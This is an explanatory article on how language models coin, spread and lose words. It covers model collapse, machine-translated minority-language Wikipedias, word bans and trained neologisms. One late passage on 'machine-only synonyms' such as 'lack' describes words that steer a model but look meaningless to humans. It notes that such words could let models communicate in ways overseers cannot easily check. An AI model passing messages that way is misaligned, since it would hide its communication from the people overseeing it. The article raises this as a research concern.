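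The model would then have no information about the term, including the fact that it is false. If a user pasted in a sentence from one of the 22 papers, the model's explanation would have to be based on the term's parts, and it might match the conclusion that Elsevier's editor reached. The filter also wouldn't affect a chatbot that finds the papers through live search.

A more careful method would keep the corrections and remove or repair only the mistaken uses, as MDPI did when it changed "vegetative" to "scanning". Somebody could do this by hand for 22 papers, but not for errors that nobody has found. Kevin Witzenberger, one of the researchers behind the study, expects many such errors. He said in Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* that "lots of other problematic or nonsense words" can get into a model.

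Corrections also need to include the false term. The retraction notice from *Cureus* mentions a fictitious disease but not the word "bixonimania". Someone who searched for the name wouldn't find it in the text of the notice, and training a model on the notice wouldn't teach it which disease was fictitious.

### Has a term coined by a model spread this way?

The two cases differ in origin and in how much the models are known to have done:

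| | "Vegetative electron microscopy" | "Bixonimania" |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it | Software that misread columns, and authors who confused two Farsi words | A researcher, as a test |
| What gave it authority | Journal papers and an editor's defence | A fake university, preprints and a journal article |
| What models did | Completed old passages with it | Presented it to users as a real disease |
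| What held it back | Readers, a screening tool, corrections and a retraction | Press coverage, a retraction and withdrawals |

There seems to be no documented case of a model coining a term that then spread through search results into human writing. "Actorive" reached only Google's AI answer, which gave it a false history.

Translation software may have produced the false term "Khalid ents". According to a reader's comment under the Retraction Watch article, the phrase sometimes appeared when scholars used a translation program on papers containing "lìdé shùrén", a Chinese slogan about cultivating morality and educating people. The program supposedly translated "lìdé" as the name Khalid and "shù", which can mean "tree" as well as "to plant", as "ents", the walking trees of fantasy novels. The comment names no papers, and even if the account is true, the scholars may never have noticed the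 phrase in their own articles.

To document a full case, researchers would need a dated record of the conversation in which the model produced the word, and a search showing that nobody had used it before. They would also need to find people who learned the word from a search engine or chatbot and used it in their own writing. This last step is the hardest because a chatbot may have written the pages where the word appears, as with the false Japanese words.

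## What happens when models learn from text that earlier models shaped?

If people pick up the words that models overuse, and later models learn from the resulting text, small changes could build on one another. Experiments show that a model trained only on its own output loses rare words. It is much less clear whether this is happening to the chatbots people use, or to human languages. The risk is probably greatest for languages with little text.

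### A made-up example of feedback

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people use a word in 1% of their texts. A model learns from those texts, but its later training makes it use the word three times as often, in 3% of its texts. People who read its output move a tenth of the way toward its rate, so their own use rises to 1.2%. The next model learns from the new human texts and triples the rate again, to 3.6%, and people again move a tenth of the way toward it, to 1.44%.

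If $p_t$ is human use in round $t$, $k$ is the model's use as a multiple of human use, and $a$ is the share of the gap that people close, then

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + a(kp_t - p_t) = p_t\,[1 + a(k-1)].$$

If the model uses the word three times as often as people do ($k = 3$) and $a = 0.1$, human use grows by 20% a round and passes 6% after ten rounds. If the model instead uses the word half as often as people do ($k = 0.5$), human use falls by 5% a round and drops to about 0.6% after ten.

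The growth depends mainly on assuming that every new model triples whatever rate it learned. If the model stayed at 3% regardless of what people did, human use would go from 1% to 1.2% to 1.38% and never pass 3%. The example also assumes people keep copying at the same pace. Neither assumption held for "delve", which newer OpenAI models used less and some people began to avoid.

The formula also shows why this kind of feedback can't start a new word. If people never use a word, $p$ is zero, and three times zero is still zero. An invented word like "actorive" has to enter human use some other way first.

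*Technohybridism* (2026) calls a loop like this one "open", because people or institutions select which of a model's words persist. A loop is "closed" when models learn directly from model output, as in the loop that spread "goblin" inside OpenAI's training. Most experiments study closed loops, which researchers can run without waiting for people to change how they write.

### Why rare words disappear first

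When developers repeatedly train models on text that models wrote, rare forms disappear and the output becomes less varied. This is called model collapse, and the best-known paper on it is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). Researchers now use the term for several problems, and *Position* (2025) distinguishes eight definitions. The loss of rare forms is the one that matters for vocabulary.

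Chance alone can cause it. Suppose a model writes 30,000 words of training text for its successor. If a word has frequency $\pi$ and the text has $n$ words, the probability that the word never appears is

$$(1-\pi)^n \approx e^{-\pi n}.$$

A word expected to appear once has a 37% chance of being absent. The chance falls to 0.7% for a word expected five times and practically zero for one expected thirty times. If the next model can only use whole words from its training text, an absent word cannot return. By this calculation, a word that starts with one occurrence has about a 14% chance of surviving twelve rounds.

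Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested this with a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. The first version learned from 30,000 words of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later version learned only from its predecessor's output. After twelve rounds, the training text contained 20% of the original rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common). A calculation based only on chance in sampling predicted the results at every stage to within three percentage points, so the model could lose rare words without any bias against them.

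Larger models have some protection against losing rare words. Le also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, restarting from its original pretrained version each round. After ten rounds of training on the model's own output, 59% of the rare words remained, compared with the 33% expected by chance alone. The pretrained version had probably kept words that were missing from the latest training text. In a further test on research abstracts, models that continued from their predecessor's weights became worse at predicting rare words than models that started afresh.

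### A smaller vocabulary can look more varied

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023), a model went through six rounds of training on news summaries, scientific abstracts or stories. Its output became less diverse in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning, most of all in the stories.

But whether the text becomes less varied can depend on the measure. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds. In samples of 13,000 words, the last version used 24% fewer different words than the first. Yet the chance that two words picked at random from the text were the same fell by almost half, because the most common words had become less dominant. The share of distinct words in a 100-word passage also rose, from 0.746 to 0.841, so a reader could find every page more varied than before and not notice that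 many rare words had gone.

Sampling settings also affect diversity. In Srivastava's experiment, a low temperature reduced it on every measure and a high temperature increased it. This difference appeared at temperatures close to 1, the setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

Some words that people associate with chatbots may spread through self-training alone. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (Liu, 2026), connectives such as "however" and "moreover" became 126% more common after ten rounds of self-training in GPT-2, and em dashes rose by 29%. Question marks fell by 92% and passives by 56%. Across five models, a grammatical feature's complexity predicted its decline better than its rarity did, so chance loss of rare forms can't be the whole explanation. But for GPT-2 alone, the link with complexity could be due to chance (p = 0.14). None of the models had received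 preference training, which probably affects chatbots' vocabulary more.

In the same GPT-2 experiment, irregular past-tense verbs also became 52% less common, while regular "-ed" forms rose by 80%. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report a similar shift towards regular forms in English, German and Turkish, using two larger models. They compare it to how a language gradually loses its irregularities when people learn it from one another in a chain.

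At least some of the fastest losses of variety in experiments come from a programming choice. A model uses random numbers to pick its words, and a program called vLLM can give every text in a batch the same ones. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that reusing those numbers in every round of training keeps favoring the same phrases. In one model, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 98% to 15% in three rounds. When they changed the numbers each round, it fell only to 95%. They identified one published experiment whose data show signs of this repetition, but nobody knows how many others have the problem. Without the reused numbers, most of their models still changed, but slowly.

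### Keeping human text in the mix

The experiments so far mostly discard the human text after the first round, but developers can keep it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a collection of children's stories. Later models became steadily worse at predicting real stories when the researchers replaced the earlier text with each model's output, but not when they added the output to all the earlier text.

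They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. If new text replaces old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If text accumulates, the batch from round $i$ is only about $1/i$ of the collection, and the squared error it adds shrinks as $1/i^2$. The sum

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots$$

never exceeds about 1.64, however many rounds there are.

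The experiment is weaker evidence about rare words than its conclusion might suggest. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in language simple enough for a kindergarten child, so the test used no human text and there were few rare words to lose.

Le's counts are more useful here. The table gives the share of the original rare words still in the training text at the end.

| Text used in each round | Simple word model, 12 rounds | OPT-125m, 10 rounds |
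|---|---|---|
| Model output only | 20% | 59% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 69% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 81% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 89% |
| All earlier text kept | 100% | – |

The 100% figure is true by definition because the original text never leaves the collection, so it doesn't show that the last model uses all those words.

A little human text goes further than one might expect. In the simple model's 10% condition, the fresh text contained only 15% of the rare words, but the whole training text kept 49%, because the copied part preserved words from earlier rounds. Let $q$ be the share of rare words present, $\phi$ the share that fresh text supplies, and $\sigma$ the chance that copying preserves a word. When losses and gains balance,

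$$q = \phi + (1-\phi)\sigma q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{\phi}{1-(1-\phi)\sigma}.$$

With $\phi = 0.15$ and an assumed $\sigma$ of 0.8, $q$ is 47%, close to what Le measured. The loss stops there, with about half of the rare words gone.

This helps explain a dispute about the remedy, in which the two sides measure collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as collapsed if its error keeps growing, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) compares training on mixed data with training on real data alone, and finds that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The two findings can both be true, because a model trained on mixed data can stop getting worse and still be worse than one trained only on human text. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares of human data are not enough and that earlier work underestimated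 the amount needed. Le's figures for 10% support this argument if the aim is to keep most rare words.

### When the human text changes too

All these remedies need human text that models haven't influenced, and new text like that is becoming hard to find. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that chatbots have processed most of the recent biomedical papers. Le's test on research abstracts has this problem too, because its "human text" consists of computational linguistics abstracts from January 2023 to October 2026, and many of their authors probably had a chatbot's help.

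Removing machine-written text wouldn't fully solve this if people's writing habits had changed. In the made-up example, a word that models underuse becomes 5% rarer in human writing each round, so adding more of that writing to the training data can't restore the word's old frequency.

Developers can keep using text from before ChatGPT, but it doesn't contain new words. Le simulated a changing vocabulary by drawing the fresh text from a window that moved through Darwin's book and *Moby-Dick*. When the window stood still, training data with 30% fresh text contained 81% as many of the current rare words as entirely fresh text would. That fell to 70% when the window moved on completely every round, because copied text can't contain words that have only just arrived. Models likewise need recent human text to learn newly coined words, so developers would want both old and new text.

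So far, the objection is stronger for edited writing than for people's own language. Anderson and colleagues describe the shift in unscripted speech as moderate and selective, and the rise of "delve" in podcasts didn't last. In the experiments described here, the human text doesn't drift towards the model's. Researchers could simulate this drift by shifting the word frequencies of the fresh text slightly towards the previous model's output before each round, then checking how much pre-ChatGPT text is needed to stop the drift.

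### Machine-translated Wikipedias

English has so much text that even many bad pages may make little difference, but Irish has far less. Scannell, in *Minority Language Wikipedias in an AI-Dominated World*, estimates that everything ever written in Irish comes to less than a billion words, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens. Developers routinely include Wikipedia in multilingual training data, so Wikipedia's quality matters much more in a small language.

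Jacob Judah investigated the problem for MIT Technology Review in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). The estimates come from different people:

- **Greenlandic.** Kenneth Wehr, who managed this edition, found that people who didn't speak the language had written almost all of its articles, some of them with machine translation. He deleted most of them.
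- **Inuktitut.** The magazine's own audit of this Canadian Inuit language estimated that more than two thirds of pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages.
- **Four African languages.** Volunteers on these editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations.

These figures are good reason to worry about the training data, but they don't measure its effect on later models. A model that has seen very little Greenlandic will make mistakes even if every page it learned from is correct. To separate the two causes, researchers could train one model with the suspect pages and another without them, then have fluent speakers compare the results. Impressions of current chatbots also vary, and the news site Polar Journal called ChatGPT's translations into Greenlandic impressive.

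The Irish Wikipedia has similar problems. According to Scannell, two users who didn't know Irish well created most of its articles, and less than 1% were acceptable for a high-quality collection of Irish text. Many of the rest are formulaic articles of one or two sentences, so the low figure doesn't mean that they all contain false words.

Many of the mistakes Scannell lists are real Irish words with the wrong meaning. A translation of "bow tie" uses the word for a tied score, and "values and mores" becomes "values and more". Wikipedia's translation tool uses Google Translate to produce a draft for the user to correct, and Scannell warns that it can mislead even good speakers. ChatGPT's invented Irish words may come partly from text like this, but a lack of Irish text could also explain them.

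Refusing to translate into small languages would also have drawbacks. For *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a project to extend machine translation to many more languages, researchers interviewed speakers of languages with little digital text. Many saw translation as a way to preserve their language and culture, and interviewees repeatedly mentioned Wikipedia.

### "Losing our Tail, Again"

*Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2026) makes the broadest case that models could impoverish human languages. It is a position paper that argues from other people's results and reports no new experiment. The "tail" is the long list of words and forms that people rarely use.

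Vanmassenhove argues that because models predict likely text, they tend to overproduce common forms and underproduce rare ones, and that the difference grows as their output enters later training data. Printing and spell-checkers also favoured some forms over others, but people still did the writing. People have reasons to keep a language varied, because they want to name new things, be creative, and show which groups they belong to. Models have no such motives, so if they produce more and more of a language's text, nothing counteracts the trend towards common forms.

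The best measurements of this effect come from machine translation. Research by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, beginning with *Lost in Translation* (2019), found that translation systems favour frequent words and forms. The English word "president" can be masculine or feminine in French, and the systems chose the masculine "président" too often. When the researchers trained systems repeatedly on translated text, the feminine plural "présidentes" disappeared. Without it, a system cannot correctly translate "presidents" when all of them are women.

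Vanmassenhove argues that the effects in translation systems carry over to human languages, but nobody has shown, for example, that French speakers use "présidentes" less because of machine translation. Vanmassenhove also assumes that small languages and those with many word forms will suffer most, which is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. Vanmassenhove acknowledges that the long-term effect on human language is uncertain, that future models may behave differently, and that other researchers might see a more uniform language as more efficient.

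The rise of "delve" in scientific abstracts doesn't fit the theory well. The paper cites it as a sign that models push writers towards statistically likely wording, but "delve" was a rare word that ChatGPT overused. Models can evidently make rare words common as well as make them disappear. Preference training seems to determine which happens in some cases, so word frequency alone can't predict which words a language will lose.

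Vanmassenhove's point about measurement is stronger. One chatbot answer may have a more varied vocabulary than one person's, but millions of chatbot answers may not differ from one another in the ways that millions of people's answers do. Comparing single texts can't show this, just as the shrinking vocabulary didn't show up in Srivastava's 100-word passages.

### Why a false word is harder to correct in a small language

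Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bad translation puts a false word on 50 web pages. A model will almost never choose that word if the correct one appears on a million English pages. In a smaller language where the correct word appears on only 20 pages, the false word will look like the standard form. "Bixonimania" also had little competing text in English until journalists exposed it, but they are unlikely to report on a false everyday word in Greenlandic.

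Someone also has to notice the mistake. A false word can stay in a Wikipedia edition for years when most of its editors don't speak the language, and learners may take it for a real word they haven't learned yet. Even fluent speakers may be unsure about a technical term, especially if they normally discuss the subject in English or Danish.

Reference works offer limited help. Greenlandic has had an online dictionary since 2010, and the country's language secretariat has published a translation tool. Polar Journal reports that both have shortcomings and work only between Greenlandic and Danish. Greenlandic also forms long words by adding many endings to a stem, so no dictionary can list every correct word, and a word's absence from one is weak evidence that it is wrong. Irish is better placed because it has standard terms for many of the things ChatGPT invented words for.

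Correcting a language also requires someone with the authority to decide what is correct. Scannell says judging what counts as "good Irish" for training data puts him in a role he doesn't want and isn't qualified for. Baker (2026) reports in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* that developers of Inuktitut language technology in the Canadian Arctic want it to remain community-owned. Their stated reason is to guard against malicious uses of AI, but community ownership could also let speakers decide which words a model learns.

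## Should models avoid new words, flag them or coin them freely?

Developers could stop a model from using certain words, have it flag words it makes up, or let it coin words whenever they seem useful. No single policy covers every case. A ban needs a list of words, so it suits overused words such as "delve" better than new ones. Flagging new words would not address the overuse of "delve".

The rules that developers publish cover clarity and overused words more than coining. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) is the French version of a page of standing instructions for its chatbot, Claude. It tells Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" because they "come off as disingenuous", but it has no rule about invented words. In a summary of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI says the guidance on style covers formatting and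 delivery and aims for clarity.

### Telling a model not to use a word

The easiest way to suppress a word is to tell the model not to use it, but how well this works depends on the model. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) tested it on em dashes, which are punctuation but pose the same problem. GPT-4.1 normally wrote 11.5 of them per 1,000 words. When told to avoid both em dashes and formatting such as bullet points, it still wrote 3.9. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 8.5 to none, though the formatting instruction by itself had almost eliminated them.

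Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, tested word bans with the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. They gave two small models 194 Italian cards. Google's Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words and their related forms in 34% of its descriptions without a ban and 91% with one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did so in 72% when it answered directly and 97% when it reasoned first. Its remaining errors after reasoning were all related forms, the equivalent of using "driver" when "drive" is banned.

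The bans did not clearly make the descriptions less informative. But Candussio and colleagues measured this partly by having the same two models guess the words, and both guessed poorly. When Gemma guessed from the descriptions it had written under the instruction, the right word was among its ten most likely guesses only 11% of the time. Such an insensitive test could miss a moderate loss of quality.

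### Lowering a word's probability

The program that picks a model's tokens can enforce a ban directly, but simply blocking tokens causes damage. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", blocking the first token also blocks every other word that begins with it. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, avoid this by waiting until the whole word has appeared. Their program then goes back to the word's first token, lowers that token's probability and picks again. If $s$ is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1, the new probability is

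$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}.$$

In one example, "tapestry" is on the list and a user asks for an essay about tapestry weaving. The model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "mural", 0.0005. With the ban's strength set to $s = 0.2$, the probability of "tapestry" falls to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as probable, and the program ignores any token less than a tenth as probable as the leading one, so the model writes "tapestry". At a strength of 0.4, this soft ban removed about 90% of the listed patterns from ordinary stories but let the model use them when a user asked for them.

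Going back and picking again slowed the model's writing by 69% with 1,000 words and phrases on the list, and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues therefore also trained Gemma 3 12B to avoid the listed patterns on its own. They compared a common form of preference training with a more targeted method they developed. Their method changes the probabilities of a banned pattern's first token and several alternatives, while keeping those of other tokens close to their original values.

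| Training | Patterns on the list | Patterns removed | Writing score | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| Targeted | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| Targeted | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| Common method | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| Common method | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

The common method removed slightly fewer of the patterns and did far more harm. Blocking tokens outright was even worse, with a writing score of 28 for the longest list. However, GPT-5 gave the writing scores, and a language model may share the biases that made these patterns common. Paech and colleagues recommend repeating the test with human raters.

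### Aiming for the human rate

People also use most of the words and constructions that models overuse, so removing them completely creates a new difference from human writing. *Artificial Epanorthosis* argues that developers should aim for the rate at which people use a construction in each kind of text. Its tests show that training can easily go too far. An add-on trained on plainly worded answers cut the "not X but Y" construction in a model's Italian from 75.4 to 1.7 uses per 10,000 words. People use it about 12 times per 10,000 words in argument and 14 in speeches.

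Running the add-on at three quarters of full strength came closer to the target, with a rate of 12.3 in argumentative texts. But in speeches, the construction had already disappeared at half strength, so one setting can't suit every kind of writing. In English question-and-answer posts, the models tested used the construction only about a sixth as often as people did, and a general ban would widen that gap. These were small pilot experiments, and the results for partial strength come from only six prompts.

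A fixed list of words also goes out of date. Kosch and colleagues tracked 17 marker words in papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. By 2024, eleven were used more than twice as often as in 2021–2022, but by 2026, seven of those eleven were used less often than in 2021–2022. A model that followed a list from 2024 would avoid words that people in the field now use less than before ChatGPT.

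### Changing the data or the reward

Filtering the training data or changing the reward can prevent a habit from forming. OpenAI did both after its problem with goblins. But a company can remove a faulty reward only if it can identify it, and raters' general preferences are harder to correct than a reward designed for one personality.

Juzek and Ward describe the overuse of certain words as a kind of misalignment, in which a model's vocabulary may suit the people who rated its answers but not its users. Developers could have users rate the wording instead, but users also disagree with each other. Many Nigerians consider "delve" an ordinary word, so a reward based on American readers' dislike of it would make the model worse for Nigerian users. A reward for short, common words would similarly make the model worse for specialists who need technical terms.

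### Does another word take the banned word's place?

Banning a term sometimes leads a model to replace it with a less clear one, according to *Stop Claude from inventing jargon*, a July 2026 mcp.directory article for users of AI coding tools. After "blast radius", a term for how much a failure would affect, was banned, Claude wrote "impact surface" instead. Engineers already know "blast radius", so the replacement was harder to understand. This is one website's anecdote, with no count of how often it happened.

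*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) has better evidence that a style can persist when its typical words are banned. The developers of Lita, an AI companion, told it not to write poetically and named particular words to avoid. Per character of text, those words were 9 to 15 times rarer in its messages than in texts it wrote without the instruction. But other words for sights, sounds and sensations were still about twice as common as in the messages of the people it talked to. This doesn't show that the ban made those other words more common.

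The same thing happens with ideas. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told models not to mention certain concepts, then looked for those concepts in the models' internal activity and in their text. The models could avoid the words, but the concepts still measurably influenced what they wrote. For example, a model describing a kitchen without mentioning knives might write about chopping boards. This influence is a problem if the goal is to suppress a dangerous topic, but it matters less for "delve", because a model that avoids the word should still be able to write that a study examines something.

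A ban on vocabulary fails if the model starts to overuse the replacement. Paech and colleagues' main score can't detect this, because it counts only the patterns on the list. Their measure of variety would probably catch a severe case, but it could miss a single newly overused word. A more direct test would be to search the model's output again after the ban for newly overused words.

These lists could not have stopped "actorive", because nobody had put it on one. A developer could instead allow only words found in a dictionary, but that would block names, recent human coinages and many correct words in a language like Greenlandic. Instructing a model not to invent words is more practical, but this works reliably only if the model can distinguish existing words from new ones.

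### Flagging a new word

A model that flagged its new words would define each one at first use and mark it as new. For example, the chatbot that wrote "actorive" could have added "meaning centred on the agent; I found no earlier use of this word". Rips would then have known not to look for it in a dictionary, and could have asked for a familiar term instead.

mcp.directory recommends part of this policy for Claude: a definition of at most twelve words the first time any non-dictionary term appears. The article responds to a popular Reddit thread about Claude's "made-up compound words" in project plans. One commenter complained that Claude had started writing "IV" for "initialVerification", a name in his program. An undefined abbreviation causes more trouble in a plan than in a conversation, because people who read the plan later can't ask what it means.

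The model's own word isn't enough to tell whether a term is new, because a model has no reliable record of what was in its training text. Google's AI, for example, gave "actorive" a false history. A separate program could check more reliably:

1. Reduce each word in the draft to its dictionary form and set aside names and computer code.
2. Look up the remaining words in general dictionaries and specialist term lists for the language.
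3. Search for any missing words in books, newspapers and papers published before chatbots came into use.
4. Check that any matches are in the same language and have the same meaning.
5. If there are no matches, add a definition and a note that the search found no earlier use.

The dates matter because a chatbot may have written a recent web page. The fourth step would have excluded the Latin form that happens to be spelled "actorive". A word that people coined after chatbots arrived would need a separate search of recent text and some check on who wrote it. The note should claim only that the search found nothing, because many real words are missing from dictionaries and archives.

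Such a program would still make mistakes. Rossini and van der Plas's search of Reddit, for example, produced many false candidates and missed most of the known neologisms. Chatbots make fewer typing errors than Reddit users, so the program might produce fewer false candidates from their text, but missed neologisms would be harder to avoid.

Readers may also find the notes distracting, and people who copy a chatbot's text into a document may delete them, so that the new word reaches other readers without a warning. A definition might make the word seem more established, since people tend to assume that a named thing exists. The model could reduce these problems by using ordinary words unless it needs the new term several times, and by putting the definition in the sentence, where a user is less likely to remove it.

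Too many definitions are also a nuisance. When mcp.directory's writers told Claude only to "write simply", it explained "API", a basic programming term, in an article for programmers. Flagging only the words that fail the search would prevent this, but it would also miss existing words used oddly, such as "clique" for any group, which the Reddit users also complained about.

### Letting models coin words

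People coin words to name things that have no name, and a strict ban would stop models from helping with this. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) notes, from informal experience, that models can readily combine Greek, Latin or Germanic roots into a believable technical term when asked. The user can then ignore the suggestion, as people do with most new words. However, a chatbot that coins words only on request might never offer a useful name that the user hadn't thought to ask for.

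Coined words cause the most trouble for readers. A person who coins a word in conversation can see whether the listener understands it, but a chatbot often writes text for people outside the conversation. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a September 2026 discussion on the Chinese forum V2EX in which users criticised coined expressions in the output of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It also reports that Anthropic's release page for Claude Opus 5.5 responds to complaints about opaque phrasing and jargon. Neither the discussion nor the release page indicates how often the models coined words.

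The user who started the V2EX discussion also praised some of the model's technical work, so obscure wording doesn't mean the work is bad. A model could use private shorthand in its notes and write the answer in ordinary words, but people checking its reasoning would still have to understand the notes.

New words can also confuse other language systems. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which replacing one word with a human-made neologism of similar meaning nearly halved the average quality of machine translations. Newer systems may do better.

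### Teaching a model a new word

The most careful experiments on the benefits of new words test words that people add to a model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 4B a new token for a concept without changing the rest of the model. The token could appear in prompts, but the model could not write it, so the experiments are not evidence that chatbots should coin words for readers. They do show what a new word can do in communication between people and models.

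A model represents each token by a long list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues gave the new token the embedding of a neutral word, such as "single", and then changed only those numbers. For each of seven simple concepts, they used 700 training questions, each followed by a request such as "Give me a [new word] answer". The right answers had the intended quality, such as being very short, and the model's usual answers were the wrong ones. Training adjusted the embedding to make the right answers more probable.

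Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what the word meant. For a word trained to produce incorrect answers, it described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although the training had included no descriptions. They call this self-verbalization. Since a model can give a false account of its own behaviour, they also tested the description by putting it in a prompt in place of the new word. If $x$ is the resulting score for the concept, the result is

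$$\frac{x - \text{usual score}}{\text{training score} - \text{usual score}}.$$

A result of 100% means that the quality was as strong as in the training answers.

| Intended quality | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Incorrect | 103% | 127% | 24% |
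| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |

The descriptions often worked almost as well as the new word, but they weren't necessarily accurate. The one for incorrect answers included an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, which would count as incorrect whether or not the new word meant that. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, wrote the long descriptions from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, so they don't show what Gemma could explain by itself.

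A new word is most useful where English has no good description. In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer, a quality that people can't easily recognise or explain. Prompts with the new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts with five examples instead. For short answers, which are easy to describe in English, the examples worked better (92% against 74%).

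A new word also lacks the associations of an existing one. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a trained token to keep an unwanted trait, such as reckless advice, from spreading through a model during later training. Before that training, naming the trait in English multiplied the odds of a reckless answer over a safe one by at least 50. The new token multiplied them by at most about 5 in a Qwen model and had no effect in Gemma. In OLMo, the token had no such advantage, because even the word "thing" raised the odds about as much.

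### Words that are synonyms only for machines

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word they had trained to mean "one sentence long", one of its suggestions was "lack". "Give me a lack answer" means nothing to a person, but when they added that sentence to questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that has a similar effect on a model but seems unrelated to a human reader.

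The word also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Google makes both models, so this is only weak evidence that another company's model would respond the same way. The strangeness of the request can't fully explain the effect, because asking Gemma for a "record" answer didn't shorten its answers.

Some of the other odd synonyms may have a simpler cause, because Gemma seems to have described the word that training started from as well as the concept the new word was trained to represent. The new word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma listed "exact", "precise" and "accurate" as its synonyms. The new word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and Gemma listed "solitary", "lone" and "single". Repeating the training from several different starting words would show which synonyms come from the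 concept.

Machine-only synonyms could make a model harder to check. If one model told another to give a "lack" answer, a person reading the message might take the word for a mistake. A dictionary search would not flag it, because "lack" is an ordinary English word. To learn its meaning, the reader would have to replace it with other words and compare the results, which requires access to the model. Hewitt and colleagues found "lack" by asking about a word they had trained, so the experiment doesn't show that models use such meanings with one another in everyday work.

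### Three words, three different answers

Flagging seems the best policy for "actorive". The chatbot was talking to one person, who could accept or reject the word at once, and a clearly marked suggestion would do little harm. If "agentive" expressed the same idea, the chatbot should have used that instead.

A model would do better to avoid "shraitheamar", the invented Irish verb for "we sequenced", because a reader of a translation expects real Irish and a learner might remember the verb as correct. The model should look for the standard term in a resource such as Téarma.ie, Ireland's national terminology database, or rephrase the sentence with existing words. Where no official term exists, as the Irish researchers found for the organisms called Archaea, the model could suggest a word and flag it as new, so that Irish speakers or a terminology committee can judge it.

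A model should use the word "bixonimania" and say clearly that the disease is fake, which requires checking where the sources got their information as well as whether the word exists. None of the three policies achieves this. A model that avoided the word couldn't warn a patient who asked about it. A program that flags new words by searching for earlier uses would miss this one, because it would find the planted preprints and the journal article. A model that used the name freely would repeat the original error.

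### A few companies and everyone's vocabulary

All three policies give a few companies influence over the words that millions of people read. There is evidence that models already replace writers' own wording. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) found that five models removed 53% of the features that marked texts as particular varieties of English. They removed 37% of the distinctive vocabulary and 72% of the features that express things like politeness. One model changed "Kindly do the needful", a phrase common in Indian English, to "Please complete the task".

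Models also change more words than human editors do. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essay drafts with their revised versions and scored the change in word frequencies on a scale from 0 to 1. People who revised their own essays mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while the models averaged 0.48. The models were told to revise the essays in response to expert feedback, so some of their changes may have been improvements.

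People often reply that languages have always absorbed outside influence. English took "government" and "justice" from French, and many languages have since taken words from English. Even official bodies can't make people adopt a word. In 2013, France's terminology commission recommended "mot-dièse" for "hashtag", but most French speakers still say "hashtag". Han similarly argues that people can ignore chatbots' words.

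There is also evidence that models don't write with a narrow vocabulary. *SlopBench* (2026) found that the text from every model it tested was more diverse than the human text used for comparison. But as Vanmassenhove points out, millions of texts can still be alike even if each one is varied.

The reply is right that outside influence doesn't necessarily harm a language. But French words entered English through many speakers over centuries, whereas a company can change a chatbot's vocabulary for all its users in a day. The company can also reverse a mistake quickly if somebody notices it. Readers are more likely to notice a mistake if they can see the rules, so it helps that Anthropic publishes the list of words Claude should avoid. OpenAI went further and published a command that removes the instruction against mentioning goblins from its coding agent, Codex.

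Paech and colleagues warn that automatically generated lists of overused words could suppress legitimate dialect words, and they recommend that a person review each list before a company uses it. Publishing a list is most useful if its reviewers include speakers of the dialects it could affect, such as Nigerians for "delve".
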